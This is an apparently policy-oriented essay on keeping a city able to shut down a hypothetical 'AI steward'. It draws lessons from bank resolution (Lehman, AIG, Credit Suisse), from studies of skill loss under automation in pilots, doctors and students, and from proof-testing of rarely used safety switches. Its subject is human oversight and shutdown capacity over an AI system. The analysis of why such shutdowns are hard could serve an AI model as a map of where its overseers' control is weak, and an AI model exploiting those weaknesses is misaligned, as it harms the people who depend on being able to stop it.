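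The next evening the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurance group, in return for a 79.9 per cent stake. AIG had insured banks in America and Europe against losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, so its bankruptcy would have left many of them exposed to those losses. The Federal Reserve said a disorderly failure could make fragile markets more fragile and weaken the economy. Public support for AIG later grew to about $182 billion, though the government eventually got back more than it had put in.

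Officials gave several reasons for letting Lehman fail. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, said that he had never thought it right to risk taxpayers' money on the firm. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress the following week that investors had known about Lehman's troubles long enough to protect themselves. He later put more weight on the law, which let the Federal Reserve lend only against adequate security, something he believed AIG had and Lehman lacked. The economist Laurence Ball, who examined the records for a 2018 book, argues that Lehman probably did have enough security and that officials never seriously checked.

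Whichever account is right, officials had just seen how much damage a closure could do. On the day of the AIG loan, a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that it could not repay its investors in full, and savers began to pull their money out of similar funds. The authorities also had to choose between bankruptcy and rescue, because they had no power to close an investment bank or an insurance group while keeping its services running. They did have that power over ordinary banks, and they used it later that month to close Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion of assets, and sell it to JPMorgan Chase the same day.

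### What an expected rescue is worth

Lenders charge a risky borrower extra interest to cover the chance that it won't repay them. Suppose a bank borrows 100 billion for a year, has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and would repay only half if it failed. Its lenders expect to lose 1 billion, so they want about 1 billion in extra interest. If they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the government would pay them in full if the bank failed, they expect to lose only 0.2 billion and charge about that much extra. The bank saves about 0.8 billion a year before the government has spent anything. Economists call this saving an implicit subsidy.

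The subsidy also makes it cheaper to take risks. If the bank doubles its chance of failure to 4 per cent, lenders who expect no rescue will charge another 1 billion, which may deter the managers. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge only another 0.2 billion. Shareholders keep the profits if the gamble succeeds, and taxpayers bear much of the loss if it fails. Similarly, the vendor of an AI steward could have less reason to spend money on finding faults if it knows that the city can't drop it.

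Researchers have looked for this effect in bond prices. Acharya and Anginer found that before the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, risk had less effect on the interest rates paid by large financial firms than on those paid by small financial firms or large firms in other industries. The difference between large and small financial firms disappeared after 2012. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Berndt, Duffie and Zhu estimated that investors thought bailouts of the largest American banks much less likely after the crisis than before it. For the same risk of insolvency, these banks paid about 2.7 times as much to borrow in wholesale markets as they had before the crisis.

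*Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reported that the subsidy fell in Europe and the United States but not in Asia, where credit rating agencies also had less faith in governments' plans for closing banks. The Financial Stability Board (2021), which coordinates the financial regulators and central banks of the major economies, judged that the reforms had made banks sturdier and easier to close. The economist Martin Hellwig's *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a reply to the draft of that evaluation, argued that too big to fail was "still with us" and that the Board took too narrow a view of what banks' own capital does. A bank with ample capital has less need to sell assets after a loss, which protects other banks as well.

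Bond prices show only what investors expect a government to do. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note based on an early version of the research by Berndt and colleagues, left open whether governments would have the resolve to use their new powers the next time a large bank neared failure.

### Making a large bank closable

The new powers follow an international standard that the Financial Stability Board drew up and the G20 endorsed in 2011. The standard describes a process called resolution, in which the authorities take over a failing bank, keep its essential services running, and make its shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

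The first step is to plan. In the United States, large banks write plans for their own failure, called living wills. In Switzerland, the bank writes a recovery plan for saving itself and an emergency plan for keeping essential Swiss services going, while the regulator, FINMA, writes the resolution plan for the whole group.

The second is to have the bank issue debt that can absorb losses. For example, a bank might have 100 of assets, funded by 85 of deposits and other ordinary debts, 10 of special "bail-in" bonds, and 5 of shareholders' money. If it loses 7, it has 93 of assets and owes 95, so it is insolvent. The authority then cancels the old shares and converts the bonds into new shares. The bank now owes 85, and the former bondholders own the remaining 8. Neither depositors nor taxpayers lose money, but the bank has no more cash than before. The holding company at the top of the group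 issues the bonds, so the home country's regulator can do this at that one company while the subsidiaries abroad stay open.

The third step is to separate the functions that society can't do without. This is hard because large banks are complicated. They average more than 1,000 subsidiaries in over forty jurisdictions, according to Liberty Street Economics. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) describes how the two big Swiss banks, Credit Suisse and UBS, moved their Swiss deposits, short-term loans and payment services into a separate company with its own banking licence. The main companies in each group also had to be able to reach payment systems independently and keep receiving services such as IT if the rest of the group failed. If resolution of the whole group didn't work, FINMA could put the group into bankruptcy and keep the Swiss company running.

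### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse had plenty of capital by the measures of its regulator, FINMA, but after years of scandals and losses its clients no longer trusted it. In October 2022, after rumours spread on social media, customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs. FINMA spent the following months turning its general resolution plan into documents it could sign. In November the bank and about seventy officials from Switzerland and abroad rehearsed the valuation with live data, and by early February FINMA considered the documents 90 per cent ready. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning only months before it collapsed.

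On 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, the chairman of the Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder in Credit Suisse, ruled out investing any more. Customers again rushed to withdraw their money, and by Sunday 19 March Credit Suisse could not continue without help. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had a resolution order ready to sign and a candidate to chair the bank, and foreign regulators had assured it that they saw no obstacle. The order would have raised the bank's capital by about 73 billion francs and roughly tripled its capital ratio by Monday's opening. Instead, the government announced that evening that UBS would buy Credit Suisse.

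| | Resolution, as planned | Sale to UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | lose everything | receive 3 billion francs in UBS shares |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds | lose about 16 billion | lose about 16 billion |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | 57 billion becomes shares | keep their bonds |
| Public loans | needed | needed |
| Public guarantee against losses | none planned | up to 9 billion, after UBS bears the first 5 billion |
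| Emergency law | needed | needed, partly to bypass shareholder votes |

According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the government and the central bank made 257 billion francs available, and the banks drew 168 billion of it. UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 without using it, and the state-backed loans were repaid in full, so the federal budget suffered no loss. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, and FINMA appealed.

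### Why the authorities preferred a sale

Much of the reluctance arose because nobody had ever put a global bank through resolution. According to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland experiment by being the first country to close one. FINMA similarly contrasted a merger, which companies had carried out many times, with a bail-in, which nobody had tried on this scale. It also considered that the bail-in bonds could still absorb losses if the merger later fell through, whereas only bankruptcy would be left if resolution failed.

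The second worry was contagion. Thomas Jordan, who headed the central bank, said that resolution would be "anything but helpful" while markets were so fragile. Converting 57 billion francs of bonds into shares would have hurt the investors who held them and might have made them sell other banks' bonds. The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), which the finance ministry commissioned, reports that most of the people interviewed thought this danger much less serious.

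Converting bonds into shares also raised a legal problem in the United States, where many of the bondholders were. American law treats the conversion as a sale of securities, which the bank must either register or fit under an exemption. Registration takes longer than a weekend, and the American regulator doesn't confirm exemptions in advance. FINMA had worked on the problem for months and was reasonably confident that an exemption would apply, but not certain.

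Finally, the plan was designed mainly for a bank that had lost its capital, as UBS had in 2008, but Credit Suisse was losing its customers. More capital might not have brought them back, and it would not have provided the cash to repay those who were leaving. The bank needed loans for that, and Switzerland had no ordinary law that let the state guarantee central-bank lending to a bank in resolution. The Financial Stability Board had recommended such a backstop in 2016, and by 2018 both FINMA and the central bank wanted one. The government settled the outline only in 2022 and had to introduce the backstop by emergency decree. The expert group points out that the central bank had an effective veto over resolution because nobody else could lend enough, although it never threatened to withhold the money.

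### Would the plan have worked?

The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concluded that resolution had been an "executable alternative" and that the international framework was sound. The Board wrote that framework, so it had an interest in finding it sound, but its account of the preparations is detailed, and the foreign regulators involved confirmed that they had been ready. The expert group was more cautious, calling it an open question whether the plan could have worked and noting that the authorities had not yet explained in detail why they set it aside.

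The authorities had a resolution plan ready to sign but may not have decided to sign it. FINMA says it would have ordered resolution if the two banks had not reached a deal that Sunday, but the parliamentary committee, after 79 hearings, could not establish what the authorities would have done. They had prepared three options (the sale, resolution and temporary public ownership) but apparently had not agreed which to use if the sale failed. Government ministers learned what each option would cost only on the Saturday, and only by word of mouth.

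The authorities' reluctance to close Credit Suisse helped both banks in the negotiations. UBS asked for protection against losses and years of lighter capital requirements, among other conditions, and the authorities accepted some of them. Credit Suisse turned down an offer of 1 billion francs on Sunday morning. Officials warned its chairman that the bank would face liquidation without a deal, but they also improved the state's guarantees so that UBS would pay more. Credit Suisse's shareholders ended up with 3 billion francs, when they would have got nothing under the official plan. FINMA believes that the resolution order gave Credit Suisse a strong incentive to agree, and it probably did, but the bank's leaders could see that the authorities badly wanted to avoid using it.

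Investors had taken the plan more seriously. In interviews that July, thirteen large investors told the Financial Stability Board that the market had mostly expected resolution. The fall in the implicit subsidy therefore reflected a real change in what lenders believed, even though the first government to face the choice with a global bank did not use resolution.

### One large bank left

The sale of Credit Suisse to UBS made the next crisis harder to manage. If UBS fails, Switzerland has no other large bank to buy it, and a full bail-in would convert about 100 billion francs of bonds into shares, compared with 57 billion for Credit Suisse. The Financial Stability Board warns that if authorities keep selling failing banks to strong ones, the strong ones will become even harder to close.

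Reforms since then have aimed to give the authorities more choices and more practice. FINMA had assumed it would have two to four weeks between recognising the danger and having to act, but it had a few days. It now wants regular crisis exercises that include fast digital bank runs. The expert group recommended preparing several ways to break up or sell a bank, including a temporary "bridge bank" run by the authorities, because having a single plan had left officials little room to adapt. Internationally, the Financial Stability Board (2023) set out to examine whether public backstops were large enough.

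Progress has been slow. Parliament was still considering the Swiss backstop at the end of 2024. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with its own capital, which would make them easier to sell in a crisis. FINMA's *Recovery and resolution* reports that the regulator approved UBS's recovery plan in 2025, after suspending approvals for two years while UBS, the country's one remaining global bank, absorbed Credit Suisse.

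### What a city could copy

The most useful idea for a city with an AI steward is to separate critical functions before a crisis. The waterworks would need its own controls, its own data and staff with access to both, so that the council could stop the steward elsewhere without losing water. Labelling water as a separate service would not be enough if it still relied on the steward's central program for forecasts or passwords. The Swiss version of this separation remains unproven, because Credit Suisse was sold to UBS and nobody had to run its Swiss company without the parent.

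Recapitalising Credit Suisse would have fixed its balance sheet, but the bank would still have needed cash on Monday morning for customers who wanted their money. Similarly, a council that transfers legal control of the waterworks over a weekend needs people ready to run them by Monday.

Similar institutions can also share a weakness. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators closed it but protected even its uninsured depositors, because similar banks might have faced runs. If four hundred cities use the same steward and one shuts it down over a fault in the underlying model, the others will have to decide whether to do the same, and they may all want the same replacement staff.

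Other parts of the bank remedy are harder to apply to an AI steward. Credit Suisse had a rival that already knew the business and could take on its customers, offices and employees. A city might find another vendor, but that vendor's system would have to learn the local pipes and hospitals. If the council held a copy of the steward and the right to run it, a new operator could take over quickly, much as a bridge bank does. That would help only if the complaint was about the vendor rather than the steward itself, since a copy would have the same faults.

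Replacing a bank's managers also leaves most of the bank intact. FINMA planned to remove Credit Suisse's chair and keep the rest of the leadership for the time being. The bank would also have kept some 50,000 employees who knew how to do their jobs. An AI steward makes the decisions and does most of the work, so removing it also removes the workforce.

The greatest difference is that a bank's most urgent need is money, which a central bank can create. The Swiss central bank could offer 100 billion francs within days. A city can borrow trained dispatchers only if another city has kept them.

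## What happens to human skill when machines do the work

A city that shuts down its AI steward needs people who can immediately run the waterworks by hand. It also needs people who can judge when a shutdown is warranted, and people who can carry it out by halting every copy of the system and handing over the services in a safe order. Someone can have one of these skills without the others. A retired dispatcher might be able to balance the water pressure but not know how to disconnect the steward, and an auditor might be able to prove that the steward favours rich districts but not know how to work a valve. Nearly all the research on automation and skill measures the first skill, how well people do the work unaided.

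### Bainbridge's operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people stay good at taking over only by running the plant regularly, and the machine now does that.

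When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make a few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. The expert takes over when something has already gone wrong, so the job is harder than usual, and does so without an up-to-date picture of the plant. By contrast, operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.

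An operator has to diagnose a fault before deciding whether to shut down or recover, and Bainbridge treated diagnosis as a separate skill. It depends on knowledge that people gain only by acting and seeing the results, and that they recall easily only if they use it often. Monitoring is harder still, because even a keen observer can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen on which almost nothing happens. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why they should rely on an operator's judgement of its results.

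Bainbridge was drawing out the consequences of earlier research, and she did not measure how fast anybody's skills declined. Others have tried to since.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Autopilots have done much of the flying on airliners for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automatic systems a few at a time. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

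The pilots could still handle the aircraft. With the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot which way to steer both turned off, they strayed off course on only 1 of 48 course assignments during arrival, although only 2 of the 16 said they practised flying this way even sometimes. They missed more speed and altitude targets by hand than on autopilot, but during arrival and approach the differences could have been due to chance.

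Navigating without the flight computer went much worse. Seven of the 16 pilots misplaced the point where a pilot who can't land must break off the approach by at least two nautical miles. Six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots could still tune the old radio equipment, so they had not forgotten the procedures, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next.

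One part of the experiment came closer to testing judgement than most research does. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the cockpit's warning system and made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 drifted off their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator went wrong, 15 noticed but only nine worked out the problem. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar failures. A council might similarly sense that its steward was misbehaving and still not know what to check.

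The experiment had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show whether these pilots had lost skill, or how much. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This might mean that following the computer's work preserves the skill, or only that careful pilots both pay attention and navigate well. But the pattern matches a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which trained pilots to proficiency and tested them before and after four months without flying. The pilots' handling of the controls held up well, but their recall of procedures and their mental calculations got worse.

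### Doctors who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres began using such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that they compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a relative fall of about a fifth. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

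The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so a change in patients or even the season could explain some of the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections from the published correspondence. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse at looking.

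A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

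This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not helped those doctors, so they may not have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase.

The two studies also tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. If a city's dispatchers are rusty for a few weeks after a shutdown and then recover, the loss adds to the one-off cost of changing over. If they never recover, the loss lowers the substitute's value every year, and the steward can do more harm before a shutdown becomes worthwhile.

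### Students who practised with a chatbot

The randomised trials mostly involve people who are still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then sat an exam with no help. Some classes practised with their books, some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and others used a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and gave hints without revealing the answers.

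Students who used ordinary GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher than the control group on the practice problems but 17 per cent lower on the exam. The exam loss was modest in absolute terms, about 5 points out of 100, compared with a control group average of 32. Students who used the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher on the practice problems and about the same on the exam as those who had used books. The earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, attributes the loss mainly to students asking GPT-4 for answers. It also reports that students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did not think they had learned less.

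A similar effect can appear within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. They gave some participants an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, on fractions, those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, against 74 per cent for the control group. That comparison was flawed because weaker participants in the AI group could use the AI's answers to pass the entry test. The second experiment tested everyone without AI beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 per cent and the control group 89 per cent.

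The control group probably did better partly because they had just worked through eleven or twelve problems by hand, while many of the others had been copying answers. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. Some of those who lost their AI also seem to have stopped trying. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8 per cent of the questions, against 1 per cent in the control group. Participants lost no pay for skipping, and Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day or occur in a job where mistakes matter.

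How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hint-seekers may have been more diligent to begin with. But the result fits the Turkish one, where the researchers made that choice. A steward might do less damage to its dispatchers' skill if it asked them to propose an allocation before showing its own, though nobody has tested this at a waterworks.

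Evidence from adult work is thinner. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers given AI help learned less about an unfamiliar code library. The study had 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026), which also describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants did better on data science tasks with generative AI than without it. But a good score with the tool is a poor guide to what people can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's results with AI consistently overstated how they did once it was gone. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not, but people chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also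 cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill, and cautions that the studies that found harm don't establish a lasting loss.

### Somebody else took the machine away

In all these studies, a researcher or a hospital decided when people would work without the machine. Nobody had to decide that a flight computer had become untrustworthy, or disconnect GPT-4 from a system that depended on it. The studies therefore give almost no information about whether people stay able to carry out a shutdown. Bainbridge advised automating a plant's shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and relying on people only if they can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening. A city's AI steward would rarely be simple to stop, so somebody would have to know the order in which to return the pumps, the power and the hospital beds to human control.

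Researchers have paid a little more attention to judging when to stop a steward, though mostly by studying whether people catch single mistakes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer from an AI, from overdependence, a settled habit of using AI in place of one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other. For example, a dispatcher who could still run the network by hand might approve a bad allocation without checking it because the steward is usually right.

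*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a way to test whether people's ability to catch errors declines. An organisation would give its teams an AI checking tool at different times, in random order, and regularly test every team without it. Comparing teams that had used the tool for longer with teams that had only just received it would separate lost skill from harder cases or a general trend. The tests would have to be large, because one with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures the paper's index of detection ability only to within about 0.8, while the decline in the paper's illustration is 0.37 per period.

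Even that would leave out much of what a council has to judge. To decide on a shutdown, it must notice a pattern across thousands of allocations, each of which may look defensible, and then weigh the harm against months of worse service. Someone who has never allocated hospital beds may find the pattern hard to see. But residents can tell that their own district waits longer without knowing how to run the service, so the ability to notice such patterns may not decay at the same rate as the ability to do the work.

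### A model in which skill collapses

The studies cover minutes, months or a single day in a simulator, and a steward might run a city for decades. Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, tried to bridge the gap with a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*. It follows two quantities between 0 and 1. H is human skill, and D is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Skill changes according to

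dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens at rate α and only on the share of tasks people still do, 1 − D. Learning is slow for people who know almost nothing and for people close to mastery. The small number ε lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, which happens at rate β and grows with the share of tasks handed over.

Suppose a dispatcher has skill 0.8, and the model has its usual values of 0.05 for α, 0.03 for β and 0.01 for ε. If she hands over a tenth of her work, she learns 0.0073 and forgets 0.0024 per unit of time, so she improves. If she hands over half, she learns 0.0041 and forgets 0.012, so she gets worse.

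The second equation describes how much people hand over:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, where 1 is the level of a human expert. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, with sensitivity γ, and when others delegate, with social pressure δ. D̄ is the average share of work that people delegate, which equals each person's share, D, if everyone behaves alike. In that case, if γ equals δ, as in the model's standard settings, delegation falls only when human skill, H, is greater than K + D. If people already delegate a tenth of their work to an AI with a capability of 0.9, their skill would have to exceed 1 for delegation to fall, which is impossible. So they delegate more, lose skill, and then have more reason to delegate.

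Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people with some random variation. With AI capability below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It settled at 0.59 when capability was 0.85, at 0.16 when capability was 0.90, and at 0.045 when capability was 0.95. They call this the enrichment paradox, after the finding in ecology that a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations. They put the capability threshold at about 0.85 because skill falls most steeply near there.

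That number depends on the model's settings, and it ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 as they varied. It also depends on where people start. In the equations, fully skilled people who delegate nothing stay that way at any AI capability below 1. The collapse at lower capability happens because random variation pushes simulated people past the point where they can recover. The exact threshold hardly matters for the city, because a steward good enough to run the waterworks would be well above 0.85. If the model is right, the dispatchers are at risk of this collapse from the day the steward starts.

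### How well the evidence supports it

The model takes its forgetting rates from four cases, and the method explains very little. For each one, Park, Kim and Han used a simple decay curve, so that

β = −ln(1 − decline)/time

In the Polish study, detection fell by 21 per cent in 12 weeks, which gives a rate of 0.02 a week. That rate only restates the fall, so the model would have fitted a fall of 5 or 50 per cent just as well. Many other models would fit the 21 per cent fall too. The calculation also leaves out the equation's learning term, which the collapse depends on.

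The model's inputs are also shaky. For aviation, Park, Kim and Han assume that if 38 per cent of pilots failed a task, pilots had lost about 38 per cent of their skill over 20 years. That figure matches the six of 16 pilots who flew the wrong heading in the simulator, but nobody had tested those pilots 20 years earlier. The same pilots' error rates on other navigation tasks ranged from 0 to 44 per cent. Using the 6 per cent who had trouble reaching a radio beacon would make the forgetting rate about an eighth as large. For satellite navigation, they convert a correlation between people's GPS use and their spatial memory into a 30 per cent decline, although a correlation doesn't measure the size of a decline. For education, they use the Turkish exam results, which compare classes that had GPT-4 with classes that did not, and mostly reflect practice the students missed.

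A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, and with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, the model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. But having internet access is very different from delegating mathematics to a machine, and many other things changed in schools over the same two decades. The average across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, so more than half of the decline came in the four years that included the pandemic. Park, Kim and Han acknowledge that these data can't establish a cause. They also say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they describe as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

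### One day in five without the machine

The model's most practical result comes from simulations in which Park, Kim and Han set AI capability at 0.9 and made people do a fixed share of their tasks unaided.

| Share of tasks done unaided | Average skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Requiring people to do the work themselves one day in five preserves 92 per cent more skill than having no rule. But it still leaves them with less than a third of their full skill, and a city might not want them running its pumps. Even two days in five preserves barely half of full skill.

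The simulation spreads practice evenly across everyone, but a city could concentrate it in a few people. In the first equation, someone who does all the work themselves keeps improving until fully skilled. So if a city had a fifth of its dispatchers work entirely by hand in one district, they should stay good at it while the rest decline. They might be too few to run the whole city at once, but they could keep the most important services going and teach the others.

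Practice can also make the service worse. In the earlier example, the steward was worth 100 million a year and good dispatchers 90 million, so running the whole city by hand one day in five would cost 2 million a year, as long as the dispatchers stayed that good. In hospitals, practising without the machine might mean missing a tumour, which makes it harder to ask a patient to have the unaided examination.

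Leaving practice to individuals doesn't seem to work. Many airlines let their pilots turn off the automatic systems to keep up their skills, and 11 of the 16 pilots in the simulator study said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot. But only two also switched off the steering display, and none practised navigating without the flight computer, the task on which they later made their worst mistakes. People apparently practise what is easy, so a rule for the city would have to name the tasks to be practised, including the tedious ones.

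Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training people in general problem-solving rather than set responses. Her last irony was that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. That spending would be hard to justify to a finance committee, but regular drills, which engineers also use for safety equipment, would at least let the council see what it was paying for.

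### Relearning, and people who never learned

Losing a skill matters less if people can get it back quickly. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through disuse, and describes it as the most straightforward kind of harm to reverse, at least in principle, because people can start practising again. The Norwegian results are consistent with that. But none of these studies measured how long people took to recover a skill after years of relying on AI, so we don't know whether dispatchers would need weeks or years.

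*The enrichment paradox* is much more pessimistic. It warns that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, and that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 units of time. Its own equation doesn't support this. Learning starts very slowly but speeds up as skill returns, so with the usual values the recovery to half skill takes about 92 units. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 28 to 78. Under full delegation, skill would take about 146 units to fall from 0.8 to almost nothing, so people in the model relearn faster than they forget. They stay unskilled because they keep using an AI that is better than they are, and a shutdown would end that.

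Ninety-two units could still be far too long. If a unit is a week, the city would go nearly two years without properly trained dispatchers, and if it is a month, more than seven. The learning rate fitted to school scores is lower and gives about 350 units. The most useful number may be ε, which stands for whatever helps people start again from nothing. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the 92 units to about 29. Park, Kim and Han connect ε with training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, all of which a city could keep going while the steward did the daily work.

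Unlike rusty experts, new recruits have no old skill to recover. The people watching the first automated plants had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned in 1983 that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The trials with students and novice programmers are better evidence about new recruits than about experienced staff, and they suggest that people who learn with an AI that supplies answers may learn less. The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less, and a young dispatcher might likewise sincerely assure the council that she could manage without the steward.

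Training with AI isn't always worse. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. The study followed only six doctors, and they were working without a supervisor, which is not the same as working without the software. Still, an AI that points out what a beginner has missed may teach the beginner to see it, much as the tutoring version of GPT-4 avoided the harm done by the ordinary version.

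Generational change also affects when a council should test its fallback. In the steward's fifth year, most dispatchers will have learned the job before it arrived, and they may do well in a test. By its thirtieth year, nearly all of them will have retired, along with the people who could have taught their replacements.

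## How engineers keep rarely used safety controls working

A safety switch that nobody uses can be broken for years without anyone knowing. If a pump in the city's waterworks fails, the taps run dry and someone repairs it, but a corroded wire behind the council's shutdown switch has no visible effect until a councillor presses the switch.

Engineers in the oil and chemical industries have dealt with hidden faults in rarely used safety equipment for decades. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes a storage tank whose ordinary controls keep it from overfilling. If those controls fail, a separate safety system with its own level sensor and valve takes over. This system might be needed less than once a year, so a stuck valve could go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers therefore run periodic checks, called proof tests, to find hidden faults in time to repair them.

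### How often to test

Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate λ, and engineers test the device every T hours. Just after a test, the chance that the device is broken is zero. It rises to about λT just before the next test, so on average it is

λT/2

This is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device won't work when somebody needs it. Suppose the council's switch develops hidden faults at a rate of 2 per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the average is about 0.9 per cent. With tests every ten years it is 8.3 per cent (the formula gives 8.8 because it slightly overstates the average for long intervals). If nobody ever tests the switch, the chance that it has failed reaches 50 per cent in year 40.

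Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, at this rate, yearly tests would pass about 56 times before one found a fault. A member of the finance committee could see every test pass for a whole career and conclude that the tests were a waste of money.

Testing too often can also do harm. If each test disables the switch for eight hours, monthly tests leave it unavailable 1.2 per cent of the time and yearly tests 1.0 per cent, counting both hidden faults and the tests themselves. The best interval in this example is about four months, which reduces unavailability to 0.6 per cent.

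The council could fit a second switch. With yearly tests, both would be broken about 0.01 per cent of the time if they failed independently. If a tenth of the faults disabled both at once, perhaps because the switches shared a cable or a password, the figure would be about 0.1 per cent, nearly all of it from shared faults. That is still much better than one switch, but adding two more on the same cable would hardly help.

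### What the formula takes for granted

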